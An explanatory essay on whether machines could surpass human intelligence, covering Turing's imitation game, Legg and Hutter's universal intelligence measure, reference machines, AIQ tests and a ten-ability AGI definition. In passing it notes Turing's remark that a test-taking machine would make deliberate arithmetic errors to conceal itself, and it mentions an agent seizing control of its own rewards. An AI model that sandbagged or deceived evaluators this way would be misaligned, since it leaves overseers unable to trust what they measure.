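# Could machines become more intelligent than humans? Definitions of intelligence and the objection that machines only simulate it

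## What the question asks

People have argued since the first electronic computers about whether a machine could be more intelligent than a human. Much of the disagreement is about words, namely what counts as intelligence and whose intelligence a machine's behaviour shows.

A case from 1959 contains both difficulties. Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM, reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who wrote its program at checkers (draughts). A natural response is that the program is better at checkers than Samuel, and another is that the cleverness is his because he wrote it. The same person can find both responses appealing, which hardly matters for a board game but matters a good deal when the question is whether machines could outdo people in general.

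### The two positions

Those who say that the program is better than its author are thinking of what it can do. This idea leads to the goal-achievement definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, so a chess player, a dog and a thermostat all qualify. An environment is whatever the agent acts on and gets its observations and rewards from, such as a game or a job. The definition doesn't depend on whether the agent has a brain or feelings, or on who built it. Humans are on the same scale as every other agent, and nothing in the definition puts them at the top. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a similar tone in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007), writing "Silicon machines can now play chess better than any protein machines can. Big deal" ten years after IBM's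 computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

People who credit a machine's cleverness to its author are making some form of the simulation objection, the claim that machine behaviour only simulates human intelligence. Their reason may be that a simulation is never the real thing, or that the creative agent is the human who designed, trained and directed the machine. The Spokesman-Review reported that John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, dismissed Deep Blue in 1996 as "just a hunk of junk that somebody's designed". For the 1997 match, IBM engaged four grandmasters to help its engineers, and between games the team could adjust how the program scored positions. On this view, Kasparov lost to a group of people who had done much of their thinking in advance and built a very fast machine to apply it. Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, expressed a similar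 but friendlier view in 2016, before the program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. *Google DeepMind wins Go match* (Darrow, 2016) reports that he declared humanity the winner whatever the result.

Neither position settles how impressed or worried anyone should be. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, an essay on the Kasparov match, divides the onlookers into alarmists, who took Deep Blue for the vanguard of an army of superhuman intellects, and deflationists, who took it for an overgrown cash register. Someone can accept the goal-achievement definition and still be unimpressed by Deep Blue, because chess is only one game. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* takes roughly this view, granting the machine a "little bit" of intelligence over an incredibly narrow area. It is also possible to fear what a machine does while denying that it thinks.

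### Turing's replacement of the question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) started with the question "Can machines think?" but replaced it with another to avoid the trouble over words. He refused to define "machine" and "think" by their common use, arguing that it would be absurd to let a survey such as a Gallup poll determine the answer.

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then imagined a machine taking the man's part and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He called this the imitation game, and it is now usually called the Turing test.

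Typing hides the body and the voice, so the game tests intellectual capacities apart from physical ones. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questions can also cover almost any subject. In his specimen exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. The witness declines the sonnet, finds the checkmate, and after a pause of about thirty seconds gives 105621 for the sum, where the right answer is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, he writes later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

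The imitation game measures likeness to a person, so a machine that far outdid people would have to hide the fact in order to pass. Turing conceded something similar when he said that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does, and that such a machine could fail. He replied that the objection need not trouble us if some machine does play the game satisfactorily. Passing is therefore stronger evidence about whether a machine thinks than failing is. But the best possible result is "indistinguishable from a human", so judging whether a machine is more intelligent than humans requires a different measure.

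Turing was asking about imaginable digital computers, not the ones that worked at the time. He predicted that in about fifty years, machines with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He called the original question, "Can machines think?", "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He had refused to take a poll of how people use the words as evidence, but he expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

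Turing also kept consciousness out of the test. In a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes, Professor Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that if this standard were applied strictly, the only way to know that another person thinks would be to be that person. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious but denied that anyone has to solve the mystery before answering his question.

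### Intelligence, understanding, consciousness and creativity

Jefferson's sonnet-writing machine would have to compose something, know what it had done, and feel. Arguments about artificial intelligence often confuse these demands, so the terms need separate definitions. Intelligence, on the goal-achievement definition, is the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Understanding is a grasp of what something means or why it holds. Turing pointed out that examiners already test for it with an oral examination, or viva voce, which exposes a candidate who has learnt the answers "parrot fashion". Consciousness is having experiences, such as pain or the taste of strawberries. Creativity is the ability to produce things that are new and valuable. Philosophers dispute all of these definitions, but even rough versions show that the four words differ in meaning.

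| Pair | A case in which they come apart |
|---|---|
| Intelligence and understanding | Chess computers could beat world champions without knowing when to accept a draw, a decision that, as the essay in MIT Technology Review observes, depends on there being more important things than chess. |
| Intelligence and consciousness | A newborn baby feels hunger and cold and can solve hardly any problems. Route-planning software finds the quickest way across a city, and few people suppose that it feels anything. |
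| Intelligence and creativity | An accountant who applies a complicated tax code without error does hard work well and produces nothing new. |
| Understanding and consciousness | A traveller hears every sound of a station announcement in a language she does not know. A mathematician in dreamless sleep still understands calculus. |
| Understanding and creativity | A critic can explain exactly why a sonnet works and never have written a line of verse. |
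| Consciousness and creativity | Natural selection produced the eye and the wing, both new and useful when they appeared, with no experience of producing them. |

Some of these examples are open to challenge. A reader who thinks creativity requires an intention will not call natural selection creative, and probably won't call a machine creative either. The word can describe either a product or its maker. When AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, the professional Go player Michael Redmond called the move creative and unique. He was describing the move, and one can agree with him without deciding whether AlphaGo understood it, whether AlphaGo felt anything (hardly anyone thinks so), or whether the creativity belonged to the program or to the people at DeepMind who built it.

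### More intelligent than which humans, and at what

The meaning of "more intelligent than humans" depends on which humans are meant. The comparison might be with an average person, with the best expert in each field, or with all of humanity working together. AlphaGo shows that even the first two standards are far apart. In October 2015 the program beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil, and Google's *AlphaGo* announced it as the first computer victory over a professional Go player. The program was already far better at Go than the average person. Commentators nonetheless stressed the gap between Fan, who held the second professional rank, and Lee Sedol, who held the ninth, and the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer expected Lee to win. Lee lost by four games to one in March 2016. In the five months between the matches, people knew that AlphaGo could beat a professional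 but could only guess whether it could beat the best players.

Humanity working together is a much higher standard, and a harder one to define. Even a single champion draws on other people's work. Dennett notes that Kasparov had the benefit of hundreds of thousands of person-years of chess exploration, passed on through players, coaches and books. A fair contest with all of humanity would also need a limit on how long the humans may take. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes that a tournament player has on average for a move. IBM estimated that a player of Kasparov's strength examines about three positions a second, so examining 36 billion would take about 380 years. A committee of strong players with centuries to spend on each move might well have matched Deep Blue. The contest would also need a rule on whether the committee may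 use its own computers, because a ban would remove one of the main ways in which people now pool their abilities.

Whether a machine counts as more intelligent than humans depends as much on the range of tasks as on which humans it is compared with. A pocket calculator is better than anyone alive at long multiplication, but nobody thinks it is more intelligent than its owner. When a machine wins at a single game, people also tend to think less of the game. A second speaker in the Spokesman-Review's report said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not, since a machine could bypass deep thinking in the way that an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. Under the goal-achievement definition, intelligence is measured by results, so bypassing deep thinking is not a defect. It does, however, make success at one game poor evidence of success at another. A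 system could answer medical questions better than nearly everyone, yet do worse than any good specialist and be useless at running a clinic.

The usual definitions of superhuman intelligence, such as those of the statistician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, therefore require superiority across a very wide range of intellectual work. "Superhuman performance" means only doing better than humans at a stated range of tasks, regardless of what happens inside the system, so holders of both positions can use the term without conceding the other's point.

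### How current systems are made

The systems at the centre of the present argument are large language models: neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers, that developers train first of all to predict text. The developer collects a very large body of writing and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares this with the token that actually came next and adjusts the numbers so as to reduce the average of

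−log p(next token | all the tokens before it).

If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", a network that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1 (in natural logarithms), and one that gave it 0.01 gets a penalty of about 4.6. Over an enormous number of such corrections, the network learns whatever helps with prediction, without anyone programming it in. It learns spelling and grammar first, then facts, and then the regularities of worked arguments and computer programs.

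A network that predicts text well may still be a poor assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question on the internet may be another question. Developers usually train the network further on examples of good answers, many of them written by people. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The scores may come from people who compare two answers and pick the better one, often through a second network that imitates their choices. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can score the work by whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests.

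Developers often connect the model to tools. The model can issue a command, for example to search the web, run code or change a file, and a program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. The model then issues another command, and this loop may run for many steps from a single user instruction.

People contribute to every stage of this. They design the network and the training method, and they choose the tools. They also produce the text, the sample answers and the ratings. Their goals determine which answers score well in training and what the user asks for afterwards. The claim that the human is the creative agent depends on these contributions, and it was easier to defend for older programs, where a person had typed in most of what the machine relied on.

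The contributions can also vary separately. AlphaGo began, much like a language model, by learning to predict human choices, using about 30 million moves from 160,000 games between strong players. Only then did it improve through reinforcement learning in games against itself. In 2017 DeepMind built a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games and beat the earlier program in all hundred games they played, as Scientific American's *AI versus AI* reported. DeepMind had removed the human data but kept the human design and the human goal of winning at Go. Even when human data was used, the designers influenced the program's moves only indirectly. One of AlphaGo's creators said that the team made the data sets and the training algorithms but had no idea what moves the program would come up with. Turing had wanted his definition of a machine to allow for a device that works even though its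 builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because their method was largely experimental.

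## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

The goal-achievement definition is hard to apply because "goals" and "many environments" could mean almost anything. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists then working in Switzerland and Australia, gave it an exact form. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, picked out what most of the definitions had in common, and translated it into mathematics. Their formula gives every agent, whether a person, a dog or a computer program, a single number called its universal intelligence, which they write as Υ (the Greek letter upsilon).

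### Agent, environment and reward

The formula starts from an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

Legg and Hutter chose rewards to set goals because the alternatives were too narrow. An agent with a built-in goal would have only that goal, and explaining the goal in words would exclude any agent without language, such as a dog. People train dogs with treats instead, and a dog that only wants treats can learn many different tricks. Rewards are part of the environment, so fully specifying the environment also specifies the goal. An environment that rewards checkmate sets the goal of winning at chess, and one that rewards finished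 crosswords sets a different goal.

Their example is a game with two coins. In each cycle someone tosses both coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess earns a dollar. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may be better, and a player who keeps count will discover this. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one and a player who keeps count can do about equally well, so it takes a second environment to show which of them is more adaptable.

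Formally, the agent π is a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment μ is a similar rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter do not specify how the agent chooses its actions, and they allow π to be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

The next step is to measure how well an agent does in one environment. Total reward is the natural measure, but it depends on when the counting stops. Suppose that one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 cycles it trails by 900 to 936. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually deal with this by discounting, which means multiplying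 each reward by a factor such as 0.95 for every cycle of delay. But an agent with that factor will not plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and whoever picks the factor is deciding how much patience counts as intelligent. Legg and Hutter wanted one definition, not a different one for every factor. They therefore admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, however long the interaction lasts. The value of agent π in environment μ is then

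V(π, μ) = the expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1,

where r₁ is the reward in the first cycle, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on. "Expected" means averaged over everything that chance might bring.

### Why simpler environments count more

Legg and Hutter take the "wide range of environments" to be every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, subject to the limit on total reward. This includes environments that involve chance, because a very short program can encode the rule "heads with probability one half" even though no program can predict a series of coin tosses. Legg and Hutter also point out that no law of standard physics is known to fall outside the set.

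The set of environments is infinite, so a plain average over it is impossible, and some environments have to count more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They base this on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of k, but its next value is 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Similarly, an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to act even though many hypotheses about how the environment works fit what it has seen so far. If simpler environments carry more weight, agents that act on simpler hypotheses score better on average.

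Such a bet can go badly wrong in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note by answering yes. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player keeps answering yes, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who does so in the thirteenth round. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter think the player who gets shot made the more intelligent choice. Their measure also rates the sensible player higher, because that player does better in environments where the pattern continues, and these are simpler than environments with a hidden gun.

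Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a very high K, since no program much shorter than the string will reproduce them. For an environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes how the environment behaves. A complex environment can still be easy. For example, an elaborate world that gives full reward whatever the agent does has a high K, but even an agent that does nothing will succeed in it.

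Each extra bit in the shortest program halves an environment's weight, because a bit has two possible values. The weight is therefore 2^(−K(μ)), and an environment that needs 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20. Universal intelligence is the weighted total:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), added up over all the environments μ in the set.

### How particular agents rank

Legg and Hutter estimated how several agents would score. An agent that acts at random would score near the bottom because it fails to exploit even the simplest regularities. Deep Blue would also score very low. It is superb at chess but can do nothing useful elsewhere, and chess has a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe.

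Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very crude learning program that would be hopeless at chess. The program records the rewards that have followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks one at random. It ranks higher because, on their scale, a small gain in a vast number of environments counts for more than mastery of one complex game.

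Two small environments show how the crude learner could be better. In one, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The learner cannot work this out because its table doesn't record its last action, but a version with a slightly longer memory can. The other is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward immediately, while climbing gives none until the agent slides down in the next cycle and receives a much larger one. A learner that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom apart from occasional random moves, but one that considers the next two will climb. Υ therefore rises with memory and foresight, as one would hope. Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually difficult to prove which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

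AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, ranks highest on this measure. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible and weights each by 2^(−K), so simpler environments are more probable. It revises these probabilities after each observation and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that an agent has the maximum intelligence if and only if it acts optimally given those starting probabilities. But no computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every object. Even if one could, calculating all the expected rewards would be impractically slow.

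Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher on their measure than some existing learning algorithms, and thought it difficult to know without experiments. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, which would be little help in an arbitrary environment. AIXI's score is the upper limit of the scale, and the definition does not imply that humans come close to it.

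### Dependence on the reference machine

An example with invented numbers shows how a comparison between a human and a machine would work, and how it can go wrong. Suppose there are only three environments, and the human does better in one and the machine in the other two.

| Environment | Human's V | Machine's V | K in the first language | K in the second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 5 |
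| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 |

In the first language, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The human's universal intelligence is 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.2875, and the machine's is 0.9/4 + 0.7/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.319, so the machine is more intelligent. In the second language, environment C is the simplest and A the most complex. The human now scores 0.200 and the machine 0.166, so the human is more intelligent, even though neither has changed.

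The order can flip because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The theory represents this language as a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that a reference machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments structured by logical rules. In an extreme case, one could pick a machine on which chess-related environments are the easiest to program, and Υ would then measure something close to skill at chess.

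For many uses of K, the choice of universal machine hardly matters. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that program, whatever is being measured. But even a small change in K can reverse a ranking. In the example, no value of K changes by more than 3 bits, so no weight changes by more than a factor of 8. Yet one agent's best environments can become 8 times lighter while the other's become 8 times heavier, so the order is guaranteed to hold only if one agent outscored the other by a factor of more than 64. The machine's lead was only 11 per cent, and realistic translation programs are much longer than 3 bits.

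No machine can beat humans in every computable environment, as Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. If two agents ever respond differently to the same history, some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives one of them full reward forever and the other nothing. Every agent therefore has some environment in which it can't be beaten. A machine that beat humans in every environment would rank higher whatever the weights, but since none can, calling a machine more intelligent than a human on the universal scale always depends on the choice of weights.

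Leike and Hutter also showed how bad the choice of reference machine can be, using a version of Υ with discounted rewards. They take any computable pattern of behaviour, such as doing nothing, and build a reference machine that gives very high weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the pattern. The agent then goes to "hell", where it receives zero reward for ever. An AIXI built on this machine will not depart from the pattern unless its prospects are already very poor, and while it keeps to the pattern it cannot find out whether departing really leads to hell. Such an AIXI can score as close as one likes to the minimum when measured on an ordinary reference machine. Conversely, every computable agent, including the one that does nothing, comes close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that Υ is "entirely subjective".

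Another of their constructions gives all agents the same intelligence score. It counts only the first m cycles and uses a reference machine on which every program starts with m bits that scramble the agent's first m actions. When scores are averaged over all possible scramblings, the agent's actions make no difference.

Leike and Hutter themselves call these contrived reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for excluding them. A rule could require short programs for translating to and from some standard machine, but which machines it excluded would then depend on the choice of standard. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by looking for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they imitate one another, but no such distribution exists.

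Researchers have proposed other ways to make the choice of reference machine less arbitrary. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding programs, and it may be easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) takes the universe itself as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical device that could compute it. This replaces an arbitrary choice with a fact about physics, though it isn't obvious why environments that a small device can compute should count more towards intelligence.

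*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) offers a more limited repair. It allows negative rewards and admits only reference machines that treat reward and punishment symmetrically. If one agent treats every reward as another agent would treat an equal punishment, their scores must then be equal and opposite. An agent that ignores rewards is its own opposite, so it must score zero. This removes the most embarrassing of Leike and Hutter's results, that an agent that does nothing can count as highly intelligent. But many symmetric machines remain, and the choice between them can still change which of two capable agents scores higher. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) adds some mathematical support for the symmetry condition but describes intrinsically desirable properties of reference machines as "elusive".

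Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents could change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. That may well be right for a system that beats people by a wide margin at nearly everything. But when the system is better at some tasks and people are better at others, as in the example, someone has to decide which tasks matter more before the formula can give an exact answer.

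### A superhuman agent exists on paper

Once a reference machine is fixed, Legg and Hutter's definition implies that for every human there is a finite table of instructions with a higher Υ. The proof takes only a few steps. Legg and Hutter do not give it, but Leike and Hutter proved a closely related theorem for discounted rewards.

The argument works only if the number of possible observations, rewards and actions in each cycle is finite. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, assume this because an agent should not be able to take in or send out unlimited information in a single cycle. The human must also score below the maximum, which is safe to assume because nobody chooses as well as AIXI in every possible situation. Let g be the gap between AIXI's score and the human's.

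AIXI's score is an infinite sum of rewards, none of them negative, and the sum is finite. The rewards from the first n cycles must therefore account for all but a small remainder, and if n is large enough the remainder is less than g. Now imagine a table that lists AIXI's action for every history that could arise in those n cycles and afterwards repeats one fixed action for ever. In every environment the table earns exactly what AIXI earns in the first n cycles, and it cannot lose anything later. Hence

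Υ(table) > Υ(AIXI) − g = Υ(human).

The same argument applies to any agent below the maximum, including all of humanity deliberating as a committee. Since the table is finite, a computer program could in principle contain it. So mathematics does not rule out a machine more intelligent than any human under the goal-achievement definition.

The argument does not show that anyone could build such a table. With only ten possible perceptions in each cycle, a table covering 20 cycles needs about 10²⁰ rows, and one covering 100 cycles needs about 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. There is also no general method for filling in the rows, because AIXI is not computable. The argument also does not show how large the gap is between humans and the maximum, or how much of that gap a machine of realistic size could close. Some philosophers, including Ned Block and John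 Searle, would deny that such a table is intelligent at all. Legg and Hutter reply that they care only about how well a system performs.

### Other objections

Because no program can calculate K for every environment, nobody can calculate the Υ of a person or a machine. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not be a practical test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although no one can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. A fixed test of intelligence would have the same weakness, because a developer could build a machine that was good only at the test. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it means that any statement about a real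 system's Υ is an estimate that someone might dispute.

Another complaint is that the formula ignores how much computation and time an agent needs. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out that two agents which choose the same actions receive the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation and would in practice never act. Legg and Hutter consider resource limits either superfluous or wrong in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. The example is less persuasive about time than about size. In their framework the environment waits for each action, so a committee that spent centuries on every chess move would get full credit for its play. Most people who ask whether machines will surpass humans have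 in mind a world that keeps changing while an agent thinks. An environment's rules can include deadlines, but the standard formula does not measure how long an agent thinks before each action.

Others object that reward comes from outside the agent, while a person's goals seem to come from within. Legg and Hutter accept part of this, saying that the universe contains no rewards as such and that pain, for instance, is something a person's own body produces in response to events. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. They include this system in the environment for simplicity, and because an agent in full control of its own rewards could always give itself the maximum, as a person might with drugs. The measure therefore compares how well agents pursue goals, regardless of who set them.

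The No Free Lunch theorem states, roughly, that no method does better than any other when results are averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Caution, for example, helps in some worlds and does equal harm in others. This seems to threaten the idea of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem does not apply to Υ, because Υ gives simpler environments more weight. However, this means that one agent can be more intelligent than another in general only because of the preference for simplicity, and "simple" has an exact meaning only relative to a reference machine.

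Legg and Hutter do not rule out a different theorem that would limit computable agents, though they knew of none. If someone proved that feasible machines could not exceed a certain Υ, and humans scored above it, they think this would show that human thought has an element no computer could reproduce.

*Extended Intelligence* (2022) also challenges the claim to generality. It argues that any weighted collection of tasks, even an infinite one, defines one specific task, which is to score highly on that collection. The mathematics supports this, since Leike and Hutter write Υ as the value an agent achieves in a single environment that mixes all the others in proportion to their weights. Yet coping with a world that might be almost anything is very different from winning at chess, and most people would call a system general if it excelled at coping with such a world. The objection is more damaging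 to the idea that all agents must fall into a single order. *Extended Intelligence* argues that performance has many dimensions and that no one ranking captures every comparison between agents. In the three-environment example, the table gives every score before anyone chooses a language, and at that stage neither the human nor the machine is ahead overall.

Some of these disputes may have no correct answer. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that exact replacements for a vague everyday concept can be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. Carnap judged them by their similarity to the everyday concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Chen applies these standards to six definitions of intelligence, including one based on maximising reward, and prefers a seventh, which combines the ability to predict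 the future with the ability to benefit from the predictions. In practice this definition may differ little from Υ, because AIXI also predicts what will follow from its actions and chooses the one it expects to bring the most reward.

### Estimating universal intelligence in practice

Several groups have tried to turn the formula into a usable test. Legg and Veness replaced the infinite sum with a random sample of environments, each defined by a program in BF, a programming language with only eight basic symbols. When programs are generated at random, short ones come up more often, so simpler environments count more without the need to calculate K. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in one cycle. They ran each of the others a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence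 Quotient, or AIQ.

The researchers tested a random agent, a simple program that tracks the average reward for each action, several versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a scaled-down approximation of AIXI that can run on a real computer. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order the researchers had expected, with the random agent last and MC-AIXI first. MC-AIXI did worse in shorter trials because it learns slowly. Its score rose consistently as the researchers let it search further before each move, but a longer memory seemed to stop helping after a certain point.

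Legg and Veness also tested whether the ranking depended on details of the reference machine. They changed the number of symbols available to the programs from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, and swapped the order in which the programs produced observations and rewards. The results stayed qualitatively the same. This is encouraging, but these changes are much smaller than a switch to a completely different language, and Legg and Veness describe their support for the measure as a single data point. They note in its favour that BF was the first and only reference machine they tried, so they had not searched for one that gave the desired result.

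Schaul and colleagues proposed a test that takes computing resources into account. It would sample games instead of arbitrary programs and give each agent a fixed amount of time. The agent could choose how much of that time to spend practising, and only its average score after it signalled that it was ready would count. Their measure of an environment's complexity is computable because it adds the logarithm of the environment's running time to the length of its description. They accept that restricting the test to games makes it less general, but argue that games people enjoy are more relevant than most random programs.

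None of this included humans, but an older test, the C-test, did. It uses puzzles like those in IQ tests, ordered by a computable variant of K. A person might have to continue the sequence a, d, g, j with m, or the harder sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x with g. Legg and Hutter report that the results for humans were intuitively reasonable, but they criticise the test because the person only predicts and never acts. Constructing the test also takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness note that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs.

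Legg and Veness also describe an experiment that gave humans and a program the same interactive test. The environments were tiny worlds with three, six or nine states, and the reward moved through them along a fixed random path. The humans did no better than a simple form of Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the random structure of these worlds suited an algorithm better than a person. The worlds had no language, familiar objects or other people, so the humans could make little use of what people have learnt or evolved to do well. The result is therefore weak evidence about human intelligence in general, but it fits Legg and Hutter's guess that people may have no great advantage over quite simple programs in unfamiliar environments.

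## Definitions by human abilities, learning efficiency and adaptation

The tiny random worlds in which people did no better than a simple program are probably the wrong test of human intelligence, and several definitions are based on conditions closer to ordinary life. Some use the abilities psychologists measure in people. Others use how efficiently a system learns, or how well it copes with limited knowledge and time. All of them still judge a system by its performance, but whether an existing machine counts as more intelligent than a human depends on which definition is used.

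### Intelligence tests made for people

The psychologist Edwin Boring held that measurable intelligence is what intelligence tests test. This sounds circular, but it was based on the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists explain this by a common factor, which they call g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" in machines largely without referring to this work.

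An IQ score gives a person's position among other people. Test makers usually set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about 2 per cent of people score 130 or more, and about one in 30,000 scores 160 or more. If the bell curve continued indefinitely, only one person in about 76 billion would reach 200. Test makers could not calibrate such a score, because 76 billion is roughly nine times the number of people alive. A test also has a limited number of questions, so two machines that answer them all correctly get the same top score, even if one could have answered much harder questions.

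A high IQ score is also weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person. Chen points out that developers can train a system on each part of an IQ test separately, and that researchers have built programs just to solve IQ problems. A language model's training data may also have included the questions. A good score on shape puzzles is evidence of a person's other abilities because these abilities tend to go together in people, but they may not in machines. Even among people, the meaning of a score changes over time. Average performance rose by 5 to 25 points a generation in many countries, and many researchers think intelligence itself rose by less. A machine's IQ would therefore depend partly on which generation it was compared with.

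### A profile of ten abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the breadth of human intelligence, though people disagree about what that requires. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's measure gives equal weight to ten broad abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by looking for patterns in more than a century of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues applied the measure to GPT-4 and GPT-5, language models that OpenAI released in 2023 and 2025.

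| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
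| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the questions are easy for people. One asks the system for the name of someone it met yesterday. Another asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never had one. Both models scored zero for avoiding invented answers to questions like this. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but not a fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best evaluations available at the time. This makes it harder to train a model for the test, but it also means two careful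 testers might give the same model different scores.

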